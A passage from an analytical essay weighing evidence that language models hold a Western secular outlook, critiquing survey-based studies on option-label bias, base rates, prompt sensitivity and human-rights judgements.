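| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% |
| Existential questions | 53% | 3% |

The open-weight models seem to have done slightly better than the rest. The 27 models included Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 3 and Kimi K2.5, all of which appear in the European Open Source AI Index. According to Deseret News, Mistral's model shared the top of the ranking with Grok 4.20, and a version of ChatGPT came last. David Wingate told Sinai and Synapses, which publishes on religion and science, that Chinese and open-weight models "perform a little bit more like Grok". Wingate and colleagues discuss no open-weight model individually, and they say most models average near 0.1, so a large difference is unlikely. Mistral is a French company, so its model's high rank does not fit easily with the idea that developers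 simply pass on the secularism of their home country.

### How far the AllFaith result reaches

Wingate and colleagues chose the 150 questions because they had the largest mismatch between people's expectations and models' answers, so a large gap was certain. The earlier filtering also made a large gap more likely, because the language models had instructions to keep only questions whose answers would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. The score of 0.084 therefore describes a set of hard cases rather than everyday advice in general.

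Choosing the questions with the largest mismatches also exaggerates how many Americans expect religion in an answer. Each question had about 33 ratings, so if the true share were half, the measured share would often be nine points too high or too low by chance. The chosen questions are more likely to be ones where it was too high. A new survey on the same 150 questions would probably find a somewhat lower share.

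The choice of questions may also explain a contradiction in the paper. According to its abstract, models mention religion more readily on abstract subjects such as death and meaning than on practical ones such as grief. The results section and the table show nearly the opposite. Perhaps the abstract reflects the full pool of 343 questions. If models mentioned religion in answer to many of the questions on abstract subjects, those questions would have had a small mismatch and been dropped.

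The grading is also imperfect. The paper gives GPT-5.4's reply to a user who regrets a year of mistakes as one of its two examples of an answer without any religion, but the reply ends by suggesting "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". Under the paper's rule, an answer that suggests a religious leader earns full marks, and many readers would count a spiritual advisor as one. A stricter check of the grader might raise the scores a little, but is very unlikely to raise them to 50%.

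A more basic difficulty is that the survey asked the Americans about a conversation "between two ordinary people", and someone may expect a friend to mention prayer without wanting a chatbot to do so. Their average rating was about 3, which meant "maybe". Wingate and colleagues accept that expectations and behaviour are not strictly comparable, and point instead to the weak correlation between them (0.257) over all 343 questions. This correlation is better evidence than the size of the gap because it uses the full set of questions from before the final selection. It indicates that models do not reliably bring up religion where people most expect it.

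Leaving religion out of an answer is also different from expressing a secular opinion. A model that never suggests a priest to a grieving user might still choose "very important" on a survey question about respect for other faiths. In its second study, the consortium asked 20 models for their thoughts on moving from one religion or worldview to another and rated how encouraging the replies were. Deseret News reports that models were favourable towards Catholicism, the Baha'i faith and Sikhism, and unfavourable towards Jehovah's Witnesses, agnosticism and atheism. A model with a firmly secular outlook should have encouraged a user who was becoming an atheist.

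Models tend to leave religion out until someone raises it. Wingate argues that this omission is still a position, because advice that recommends therapists and never clergy treats the secular option as normal. Developers could reply that unrequested religious advice would feel like preaching, and Wingate and colleagues call this worry reasonable. They suggest that a model could offer a religious perspective as one option, or ask whether the user would like one.

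All of this evidence is American. The argument for extending it to users in Asia is that most people in the world have a religion, so an assistant that omits religion must fail them too. That is plausible for Indonesia or India, but nobody in either country rated the questions. The omission might suit most people in Hong Kong, which is largely non-religious. The questions also don't represent Asian traditions very well. Religious organisations contributed 41 of the final 150 questions, with 26 from Latter-day Saint material and the rest from Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources. Wadsworth (2026), in *AI and Benchmarks*, summarises a webinar in which Wingate acknowledged that researchers have done far less benchmarking for Buddhism and Hinduism.

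### Liberal answers about right and wrong

If models have a Western outlook, they should also be more permissive than most of the world on matters such as sex and divorce. Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, reported that small open-weight models are. They gave the models pairs of sentences such as "In [country] divorce is always justifiable" and "In [country] divorce is never justifiable", recorded how much more probable the first was than the second, and averaged the results over five pairs of moral terms and two sentence patterns. The topics and the human answers came from the World Values Survey (19 topics, 55 countries) and a 2013 Pew survey (8 topics, 39 countries).

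On a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable), the average human score in the World Values Survey was −0.58, while the models' averages ran from 0.10 to 0.47. The models' answers also varied much less between countries, with an average variance of at most 0.021 for any model, compared with 0.075 for people. Homosexuality is one of the topics on which countries disagree most, but the model BLOOM rated it at about 0.87 nearly everywhere. Mohammadi and colleagues concluded that the models have a homogenised and "rather liberal" view, in keeping with WEIRD values.

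The claim that the models' views are homogenised is more convincing than the claim that they are liberal. The 19 topics include theft, bribery and wife-beating, which liberal Westerners condemn as firmly as anyone, so a model that averages well above zero on them is probably not expressing liberal values. It may just assign higher probability to words like "right" and "ethical" than to "wrong" and "unethical", whatever the sentence is about. The human averages are also too strict, because the researchers scored "don't know" and missing answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1 ("never justifiable"), which made them count as harsher than the harshest real answer.

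The models were also old and very small. They had between 125 million and 774 million parameters, and two were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. In a companion study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between larger models' scores and people's scores across topics and countries. Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, had a correlation of 0.44 with the World Values Survey and 0.57 with Pew. Llama 3, with 8 billion, had about 0.15 on both, and the much larger Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, was close to zero. So at least one open-weight model of moderate size reflects real differences in moral opinion, and greater size alone does not produce this. However, a correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, so Gemma could rank topics and countries fairly well and still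 be too permissive about all of them.

### The same pattern inside Europe

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, found that models do not fit all Europeans well, though the label "Western" might suggest that they do. They used the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024, which had 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek, asking each model each question 20 times in English and taking its most common answer as its view. They then scored each respondent from 0 to 1 by how close the person's answers were to the model's.

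Swedes had the best fit and Bulgarians the worst, with a gap of 0.09, or about nine-tenths of a point per question on a ten-point scale. The fit was good in Scandinavia and central Europe and poor in some Balkan and Baltic countries. To check whether this was only because some countries have more graduates or richer households, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same social make-up. The differences between countries stayed almost as large.

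The fit also varied within countries. It was better for people who had more education, had more comfortable incomes or were less religious. Muslims scored lowest of any social group, 0.035 below the average, and both they and Eastern Orthodox Christians scored well below Protestants. Wightman and colleagues suspect that questions on gender equality and same-sex couples caused part of this, since most models either refuse such questions or support equal rights. Country of residence alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in people's scores, depending on the model.

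These results are the best evidence for the view that models carry a Western secular outlook, because they come from current models and real respondents and place the models in the same part of the cultural map. They also narrow that view, since the models' answers are closer to those of secular, well-off people in north-western Europe than to those of Europeans in general. However, the answers fit people on farms and in the countryside better than people in any other type of residence, so the Europeans they match best are not simply metropolitan professionals.

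The gaps between countries are small compared with the differences between models. The models' average scores ran from 0.58 to 0.75, a range nearly twice the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to choose the middle of the scale, which is never very far from anyone's answer, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model shares a population's values.

### Nearest is not the same as near

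Shankar and colleagues' search for the closest respondents cannot show whether a model has a Western outlook, because they compared each model only with local people. One of those people will always be the closest, even if the model is far from everyone in the country.

Suppose a survey has ten yes-or-no questions, and everyone within a group answers alike. The local minority disagrees with the local majority on three questions, and Swedes disagree with the majority on six others. Model D answers like the local majority except on one question, where it gives the minority's answer. Model E answers like the Swedes except on that same question. The table gives the Hamming distance from each model to each group.

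| | Local majority | Local minority | Swedes | Closest-respondent profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Local majority |
| Model E | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Local majority |

A search among local people gives models D and E the same profile. The profile is informative for model D, but model E disagrees with the majority on seven questions out of ten, so it represents that majority poorly.

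The one-profile view concerns which local groups a model is closest to, while the Western view concerns how far it is from all of them. Both are true of model E, which is closest to Swedes but, among local groups, slightly closer to the majority than to the minority. To correct Indian models, developers would need more text from Indian minorities if the models were like model D, but more text from all groups of Indians if they were like model E.

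To tell the two apart, researchers would have to include both local and Western respondents in the same search. They would need questions that pollsters have asked in both places and on which the groups disagree. Pew, for example, has asked people in India and the United States whether belief in God is necessary for morality. The study should also report the distances alongside the usual distance between two members of the same group, so that readers can judge whether a distance of 0.3 is small or large.

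In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave ten Chinese and ten American models, several of them open-weight, a questionnaire on moral values and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce and euthanasia are justifiable. They compared the answers with those of Chinese and American respondents, and all the models were closer to the Americans. On the World Values Survey questions, similarity to Americans was higher by 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, and this gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. These figures exclude five models that refused to answer some of the questions.

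On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This can happen when a group's members differ a lot from one another. A model that matched the Chinese average would therefore also appear to lean towards Americans. Haslett and colleagues checked for this and found that each of the 20 models leaned towards Americans by much more than the Chinese average did.

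This is good evidence that even models built by local companies can express opinions closer to those of a Western public than to those of the local one. It does not show that the models are secular, since Americans are far more religious than the Chinese.

Most of the nearest respondents in South Korea and Hong Kong were Buddhists, even though the survey included many non-religious people there. This is puzzling if the models have a secular outlook. Perhaps Buddhists and non-religious people in these places answer Pew's questions so similarly that the label means little, or perhaps small open-weight models are more favourable to religion in a survey than the larger models are when they give advice. Wightman and colleagues found that models fit less religious Europeans better, but they used newer models and asked more about gender and sexuality, so their finding may not apply to questions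 about faith.

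## The view that the profile comes from the test

Sceptics argue, more simply, that the test produced the Korean Buddhist profile and the others. They say that small models often choose an answer for its letter or its place in the list, regardless of the question. They also say that a search for the nearest respondents tends to find members of the largest group, because there are more of them. If both points hold, ten models could share a profile in every country without sharing an opinion about religion.

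### Answers that follow the letter

Option-label bias is a model's tendency to pick an answer for its letter or position rather than its content. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) measured this bias in 43 models, with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, using 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. The researchers read the probabilities each model assigned to the answer letters, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, and compared them with the records of about 3.2 million Americans.

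The first sign of trouble was that the spread of a model's answers hardly depended on the question. Americans divide almost evenly when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. A given model spread its probability about as widely on both questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then put the options in every possible order, keeping the letters A, B, C and so on in their usual sequence. If a question has k options, a model that responds only to content will choose the letter A with a probability of 1/k, averaged over all the orders. The bias towards A is therefore

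bias = P("A") − 1/k.

A model that chose A 70% of the time on four-option questions would have a bias of 0.45. Every model had a substantial bias of this kind. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and training on instructions did not reduce it. All ten models in the Asian study were in or near that size range.

Averaging a model's answers over all orders of the options cancels the bias. If a model always picks A, it seems to describe a population of men when "male" is listed first and a population of women when "female" is first, so the average is an even split. After this correction, the base models' answers were close to an even split on all 25 questions. The instruction-tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but were mostly no closer to Americans' answers. GPT-4 matched people best, but its answers were closer to the census figures than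 to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

Census questions are a harsh test, since a language model has no sex or health insurance, and an even split is a reasonable reply to a question that doesn't apply. Shuffling the answers also can't reveal a weak leaning in a model with a strong habit of choosing A, because the habit will outweigh the leaning and the average will look like indifference. But the moral ratings that Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues obtained from Gemma 2 without using answer letters correlated moderately with people's. So at least one small model contains some information about people's opinions, even if a multiple-choice test may fail to reveal it.

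### Why evenly divided groups look closest

A model whose answers are close to an even split will seem to represent some groups better than others. If one group divides 55 to 45 on a yes-or-no question and another divides 85 to 15, a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a representativeness score of 0.95 for the first group and 0.65 for the second. It would get the same scores if both groups reversed their opinions.

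Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the more evenly a group's answers were divided, the closer the models seemed to be to that group. This held in the census data, in the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues had used, and in the international questions of GlobalOpinionQA. It gives a different reading of the American results, because the income, political and religious groups that Santurkar and colleagues had found closest to base models were the ones with the most evenly divided answers. People over 65 and widowed people, whom the models matched badly, had the least evenly divided answers in their categories. Three of the most heavily trained chat models did not follow the pattern when the options were in their original order, so it may be weaker in today's much larger models.

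Any study that scores a model's probabilities against a group's is open to this objection, including the one Shankar and colleagues published in 2026. The objection doesn't directly apply to their 2025 search for the closest respondents, because that search compares a single answer per question with one person at a time. Random answers will match anyone's on about half of the yes-or-no questions, however divided that person's community is. On average, they are no closer to one respondent than to another, so the nearest respondents should look much like the whole sample, which in India is mostly Hindu. Ten models that answered at random would therefore tend to have the same profile, that of the biggest groups in Pew's data.

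### Small changes of format, large changes of answer

Larger models are less prone to choosing A, but the format still affects them. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested five leading models of the time, including the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, on 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA with four-step scales. One comparison reversed the scale, and another asked for the number of the answer instead of its full text. Neither change affects the meaning of a question, but the models' answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between the average answers of the 15 countries in the data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

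They found similar instability when they tested preferences indirectly. They had GPT-4o rewrite job application letters to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models which applicant they preferred. When models had to give reasons before the rating, the preference between long-term and short-term outlooks moved by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the preference on hierarchy moved by only 0.015. Researchers therefore cannot assume either that a result is fragile or that it is sound.

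A model's answers can depend on which options it is given, as well as on their order. Earlier researchers had reported that GPT-4o valued human lives differently by nationality. Khan and colleagues also got a ranking of 11 countries when they forced the model to favour one country in each pair. When they added a neutral option, the model chose it for every pair.

The models in the Asian study were also questioned differently from the people they were compared with. Pew told its interviewers not to read out "don't know" or "refused", but Shankar and colleagues removed that instruction and listed every option for the models. On Pew's opening questions about family, politics and foreign threats, no more than 3% of South Koreans gave such an answer. A model that did so would differ from nearly everyone on that question, so the people it most resembled would be determined by its answers to the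 other questions.

People are sensitive to format too, so Pew randomised the order of the options on some questions. The problem is greater with models because they don't react as people do, as Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* They made 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from Pew's American polls and gave them to nine models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 families. No model reproduced all five human habits they tested, such as agreeing with whatever statement the interviewer makes. Every model changed its answers in response to typing errors, which make no difference to people.

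### How the answer leaves the model

Researchers also have to decide how to get answers from a model. They can take the most probable answer, as Shankar and colleagues did, or draw many answers at random, as chatbots normally do. They can ask for just a number or have the model explain its answer first. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, tried all four combinations on 143 World Values Survey questions, using four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of them, the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B, was also in the Asian study.

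He measured the average squared difference between a model's answers and a country's, with every scale running from 0 to 1. For comparison, the United States and Britain differ by 0.009, and Germany and Iran, the furthest apart of his six countries, by 0.069.

| Mistral 7B compared with Americans | Most probable answer | Many random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Number only | 0.094 | 0.041 |
| Explanation first | 0.188 | 0.022 |

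The same model is either about as close to Americans as another Western country is, or more than twice as far from them as Germans are from Iranians, depending on the method. The method most similar to that of Shankar and colleagues (top left cell) also places the model outside the range of differences between the countries.

Libovický found another problem with the best score. People's opinions are correlated, in patterns that differ by country. For example, someone who wants religion to have more influence on society may also be more likely to think that mothers should stay at home. He calculated the correlations between all pairs of answers and measured the distance between the resulting tables. Pairs of countries differed by 0.64 to 0.95. Mistral differed from Americans by 1.62 with the same method that gave the score of 0.022, because its answers were much more strongly correlated than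 people's. A model can therefore match a population's averages without answering like any of its members. He recommends at least 100 random draws per question, while most earlier studies that used random draws took between one and ten.

### Noise, signal and the Western lean

Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether the differences between models on the cultural map are larger than the measurement error. They put the map's ten questions to twelve models in 30 wordings, with ten random seeds for one of them. For each model and question they calculated

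noise-to-signal ratio = (s₁ + s₂) / s₃,

where s₁ is the standard deviation of the model's answers across seeds, s₂ the standard deviation across wordings, and s₃ the standard deviation between the average answers of the different models. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the differences a researcher wants to interpret. That was the case for 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that could be scored.

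One of the worst cases was Mistral 7B on the question "How important is God in your life?", which is answered on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across wordings, against 1.90 between models, so the ratio was 3.16. In 12 of the 30 wordings it gave no usable answer. An earlier version of the experiment referred to "the role of God" instead, and that small change raised the typical ratio for the question from 0.95 to 1.45. This raises a concern about the method of Shankar and colleagues, who used a program to paraphrase Pew's questions. Paraphrasing protects against relying on one odd wording, but the new wordings may not measure quite the same thing.

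The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 refused to rate homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings. A researcher who looks only at the probabilities of the answer letters would miss these refusals, because one letter always has the highest probability, even when the model would have refused in a written answer.

Mistral 7B moved 2.4 map units when the tone changed, the largest shift in the study, while one of the Chinese Qwen models moved only 0.11. When the tone was neutral, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map, including the four Chinese ones, fell in its self-expressive half. Their average position was 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues had found for OpenAI's models.

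The Western lean can survive so much noise because Nguyen and Ahmad define the signal as the difference between models, not between countries. If all twelve models gave the same Western answer, s₃ would be zero and any noise would make the ratio infinite, but the conclusion that the models lean West would still hold. Their result therefore weakens claims that one model is more Western than another much more than it weakens the claim that the models lean the same way. The result gives less support to the idea that the models are secular, since four of the ten, including Mistral 7B, fell on the traditional side of the other axis. Nguyen and Ahmad suspect that the lean comes partly from the instrument, a set of ten questions in English.

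### What can be inferred from a few questions

Even a stable answer might not tell us much about a model's answers to other questions. Khan and colleagues sorted 65 countries into clusters by their scores on six cultural scales, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, then repeated the sorting with fewer scales. With only one or two scales, the clusters matched those from all six hardly better than chance. This was true of both the models' answers and real people's. A model whose views on family duty are close to those of Korean Buddhists may differ widely from them in its views on other faiths.

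They also asked the models to answer as people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the countries' answers as the countries' answers were from one another. With a prompt that a program had optimised using real answers, the ratio was 1.94. But GlobalOpinionQA contains only national figures, so the models can't be compared with individuals. National averages are close together, while a model has to choose a step on the scale, as a person does. A typical Indian's answers might also be further from the Indian average than the Indonesian average is. Without a comparison with individuals, the 6.14 figure exaggerates how much the models differ from people.

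### Base rates in India

The other half of the sceptics' case would hold even if models had perfectly stable opinions. A base rate is the share of a group in the whole survey sample, before any matching with a model. Suppose that 80% of respondents are Hindu and 12% are Muslim. Let h be a Hindu's chance of being among the nearest respondents and m a Muslim's. The profile will read "Muslim" only if

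0.12 × m > 0.80 × h, or m/h > 6.7.

Even if a Muslim were five times as likely as a Hindu to be among the people whose answers are closest to a model's, the model's profile would still be Hindu.

The actual threshold is slightly higher. In Pew Research Center's sample, a Muslim would have to be 6.9 times as likely, a Sikh 12.9 times and a Christian 22.7 times. No model could have a Jain profile, because even if all 109 Jains in the sample were among the nearest 1,000, at least one other religion would have more than 109 of the remaining 891 places.

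The next table shows what the nearest 1,000 would look like if Muslims were more or less likely than everyone else to be among them.

| Chance for a Muslim, relative to others | Hindus among the nearest | Muslims among the nearest | Religion in the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 81% | 6% | Hindu |
| Equal | 77% | 11% | Hindu |
| Three times | 63% | 27% | Hindu |
| Seven times | 46% | 47% | Muslim |

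The first three rows describe a model that neglects Muslim opinion, one that is neutral and one that strongly favours it, yet all three have the same profile. So the Hindu profile in India is not evidence that the models sideline Muslims, and the agreement between ten models is not evidence that they share an outlook. The same is true of the Muslim profile in Indonesia and the Buddhist one in Cambodia. These results do not show that the models treat minorities fairly either, because the shares among the nearest respondents might reveal a large imbalance that the most common value cannot.

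Caste is a partial exception. The Other Backward Classes outnumber the General castes, so population alone would not put a General-caste man in the profile. But the two groups are close enough in size that a slight tilt toward the General castes would be enough, and Pew's sample might have one.

### A profile that may describe almost nobody

How few people fit a whole profile is easy to calculate. If 60% of the nearest respondents have each of six traits, and the traits are independent of one another, the share who have all six is

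0.6⁶ = 0.047,

or fewer than 5%. The Indian profile has eight traits even without income. At 60% each, only about 17 of the nearest 1,000 people would have all eight.

Traits aren't independent, so multiplying their individual shares doesn't reliably give the share of people who have them all. Most Indians aged 35 to 44 are married, for example, which would raise the true figure. If 60% of people have each of six traits, the share who have all six could be anything from zero to 60%. Researchers can find the true figure by counting those people, and they should publish it before anyone describes a model as resembling a married Hindu farmer.

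### The Korean Buddhists again

Base rates do not explain the Buddhist profile in South Korea. Pew Research Center interviewed 264 Buddhists there, 697 Christians and 1,112 people with no religion. For "Buddhist" to be the most common religion among the nearest 100, a Buddhist had to be more than 4.2 times as likely to be among them as a person with no religion, and more than 2.6 times as likely as a Christian. Pew did not interview too many Buddhists either. They were 12.5% of the Korean sample, slightly less than the weighted share in Pew's *Religious landscape and change* (2024). In Hong Kong, the Buddhist profile required a factor of 5.7.

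This also rules out the possibility that Buddhist and non-religious Koreans answer alike. If they did, the respondents nearest to the models would include about four times as many non-religious people as Buddhists. Something in the models' answers must have been closer to the answers Buddhists gave.

Option-label bias might produce the profile, though nobody has tested this. In Pew Research Center's questionnaire for East Asia, *Survey of Religion and Social Life* (2024), the first option usually affirms a belief or practice, such as "very important", "yes" or "yes, exists". A model that tends to choose the first option would therefore appear to believe in karma, burn incense for ancestors and pray to Buddha. Shankar and colleagues paraphrased the questions and changed the random seed, but neither step changes the order of the options, and they report no shuffling.

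Pew's published results allow a rough check. Near the start, the survey has five questions about feeling a personal connection to the Buddhist, Christian, Daoist, Confucian and local religious ways of life, and a set about whether various descriptions fit Buddhism, such as a culture or ethical teachings. The table shows the average share who answered "yes", the first option, across nine of these questions. The last column shows the factor by which Buddhists had to exceed the non-religious for the profile to be "Buddhist".

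| Place | Buddhists | Christians | No religion | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 54% | 40% | 35% | 4.2 |
| Hong Kong | 47% | 35% | 29% | 5.7 |
| Vietnam | 48% | 40% | 27% | 1.3 |
| Taiwan | 40% | 34% | 28% | 1.1 |
| Japan | 39% | Too few | 27% | None |

In all five places, Buddhists chose the first option more often than Christians or the non-religious did, and the models' profile was Buddhist. In Taiwan, followers of local religions chose that option even more often (45%), but Pew interviewed only 123 of them.

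A gap of 19 points on nine questions could make Buddhists four times as likely to be among the nearest 100, because those are the top 5% of the Korean sample and modest differences between averages become large at the extremes. If the distances in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, a group whose average is 0.8 standard deviations closer will have more than four times its fair share of the nearest 100. On 21 of the survey's opening questions, Korean Buddhists chose the first option 8.2 times on average and non-religious Koreans 6.2 times. That gap would be about one standard deviation if each person's answers were independent. They probably aren't, which would widen the spread and make the gap smaller in standard deviations, so the hypothesis is plausible on these numbers, but not by a wide margin.

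It also has a weakness. Five of the nine questions are about Buddhism, and Pew did not ask everyone whether similar descriptions fit Christianity. On the other four, Korean Christians answered "yes" more often than Buddhists (47% against 41%). Later in the questionnaire, "yes" fits a Buddhist on some questions, such as those about nirvana and visits to temples, and a Christian on others, such as those about Jesus and visits to churches. Only a count over the whole survey can show which group "yes" fits more often.

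A model that really was favourable to religion, one that always chose the first option, and one that tended to say yes wherever "yes" stood in the list would all give the same answers. Only the first of these models would justify any concern about the models' outlook on religion.

### Checks that would decide

The easiest check doesn't require a language model. Researchers could fill in Pew's questionnaire by choosing the first option for every question, then find the 100 Korean respondents whose answers are closest. If most of them were not Buddhists, that would be strong evidence against the first-option hypothesis. If most were, researchers would still need to count how often the models chose the first option, to see whether they had answered that way. Shankar and colleagues have published their code, and Pew's data are public.

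Shuffling the options would test the models directly. If the Korean profile changed from Buddhist to non-religious when "no" came before "yes", the order had produced it, but if it stayed Buddhist, the models were responding to the words. The questionnaire can already be used to distinguish agreement with religion from agreement with everything. Respondents rate how well four statements describe their views, two of them favourable (religion gives people meaning, and guides them to treat others well) and two unfavourable (it encourages superstition, and violent and extremist thinking). A model that favours religion should accept the first pair and reject the second, while a model that says yes to everything will accept all four.

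A random-answer baseline would show how much of each profile comes from the sample alone. Researchers would generate, say, 1,000 questionnaires with random answers, find the nearest respondents to each, and record how many were Hindu, male or rural. A model's result would be worth explaining only if it fell outside the range of the random results. The baseline would also show how often ten random questionnaires agree on a profile, which researchers need to know to test the claim that the models share a single one.

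Finally, researchers should report over-representation instead of the most common trait. Over-representation is a group's share of the nearest respondents divided by its share of the whole sample, so 1 means no tilt. If 40 of the nearest 100 Koreans were Buddhists, the figure would be 3.2, a strong tilt towards a minority. If 800 of the nearest 1,000 Indians were Hindus, the figure would be 1.04, and "Hindu" would appear in the Indian profile mainly because most of the Indians Pew interviewed were Hindus.

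## The view that models should not copy local opinion

Even a perfect test could only measure how far a model's answers are from a population's. Whether that distance is a fault depends partly on what the population thinks. In Pew's survey, 36% of Hindus in India would not want a Muslim neighbour. A model whose answers always accepted a Muslim neighbour would get a lower representativeness score for Hindus than one whose answers rejected one a third of the time, but many people would consider the first model better.

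On this view, researchers who report a gap between a model's opinions and survey results have described the model, not criticised it. To call the gap a fault, a critic also needs a premise about which opinions a model should express, and those of most local people are only one possibility. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis on evaluating AI, Johnson (2026) wants evaluations to show whose values a model expresses instead of prescribing what the model ought to be.

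### Majority opinion and minority harm

The case against copying local opinion is that a national survey gives each person equal weight, so it mostly reflects the largest group, and some of that group's opinions about smaller groups are hostile. A model trained to match the national result would learn to express this hostility in proportion to how common it is, even to the people it is aimed at. Shankar and colleagues worried that models undermine minority perspectives, but matching the Indian public more closely might leave a Muslim looking for a flat worse off.

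*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) proposes a way to train models on preferences from different countries. It warns that national averages can hide the views of minorities, and that cultural alignment could entrench bias "under the guise of representativeness". Its method deliberately reduces the influence of extreme preferences.

Copying minority opinion instead would not remove the problem. Most Indian Muslims told Pew that it is very important to stop Muslim women from marrying outside the religion, so a model that copied their opinion would still give answers opposing a Muslim woman who wanted to marry a Hindu. The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin, in *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, describes a tension between promoting women's equality and preserving disadvantaged cultural groups. She was writing about special legal rights for such groups.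 According to the Diversity Reading List, a catalogue of philosophical writing, she concludes that a society that thinks women should not be disadvantaged by their sex should not grant group rights that permit oppressive practices, even if the practices are said to be fundamental to a minority culture.

The argument applies only partly to chatbots, which don't grant legal rights, but the question of who speaks for a group still matters. According to Parekh's *Varied Moral World*, Okin objects to letting self-appointed leaders, almost always men, be a culture's only spokesmen. A survey partly meets this objection because women answer for themselves. But Okin also thinks that sexist cultures teach women to accept a lower status, so she would probably not treat their answers as final either.

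Susan Moller Okin's critics thought she made minority cultures look too uniform; Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, says she describes them in "monolithic" terms, through cases such as kidnapping and wife-murder. It is easy to make the same mistake with survey data. For example, the statement "Hindus oppose Muslim neighbours" is false of most Hindus in Pew's sample.

### Does cultural variety cost human rights?

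Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models with a less Western outlook give more answers that conflict with human rights. They put World Values Survey questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the open-weight models Llama 3, Qwen and BLOOM (which was trained on text in 46 languages).

For each model, the researchers first ranked countries by how similar their people's answers were to the model's. They compared this ranking with rankings on the five WEIRD traits, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Then three models, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, checked every answer against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three flagged it as breaching an article.

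| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with "Western" | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Violations: Universal Declaration | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| Violations: ASEAN declaration | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Violations: Arab charter | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| Violations: African charter | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

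Zhou and colleagues concluded that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights, and that the risk of repeating discriminatory beliefs rises with cultural representation. That range comes from comparing the two models with GPT-4 under the Universal Declaration, which gives gaps of 2.1 and 3.7 percentage points. Qwen's gap with GPT-3.5, the most Western of the five models, is only 0.1 points. BLOOM, the least Western, had fewer violations than GPT-3.5 under all three regional charters.

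The rank correlation between how non-Western a model is and how many violations it has supports the same point. Across the five models, it is 0.8 under the Universal Declaration, but −0.3 under the ASEAN declaration and 0.1 under each of the other two. The table shows fairly clearly that GPT-4 did best, but cultural variety may not be why the others did worse, since GPT-4 was also the more capable successor to GPT-3.5.

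The differences are also small in absolute terms. The lowest non-zero score for any category of rights is 0.3%, which would be one answer in about 350. If each model gave about 350 answers, BLOOM had 13 more violations than GPT-4.

A few doubtful judgements could therefore change the result, and the judges did make some. One survey question asks how often opposition candidates are prevented from running in the country's elections. GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often", and the judges counted this as a violation of political rights. But saying that an election is unfair does not make it unfair or imply approval.

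To check the judges, two of the researchers classified 150 answers by hand and asked an expert to settle their disagreements. The judges were right in 91% of cases, but a judge that never found a violation would have been right in about 86%, because only about one answer in seven counted as a violation. The researchers disagreed on 12% of the answers, mainly over gender equality and discrimination. For example, they disagreed on whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates human rights or is a personal preference. The judges got about 85% of the disputed cases wrong, so the test seems least reliable on questions like Pew's about neighbours.

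Random answering could also explain any link between the two measures. A model that chose answers at random would not resemble any particular country, so it would look less WEIRD, and it would also agree with a good share of the discriminatory statements in the survey. Older and weaker models are more likely to answer arbitrarily. Zhou and colleagues used one fixed prompt format, so they could not separate cultural variety from noise.

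The paper found no trade-off on religion. Violations of freedom of thought, expression and belief made up between 1.1% and 1.4% of each model's answers, so the models differed by about one answer. In one alarming case, Llama 3 agreed that "the only acceptable religion is my religion".

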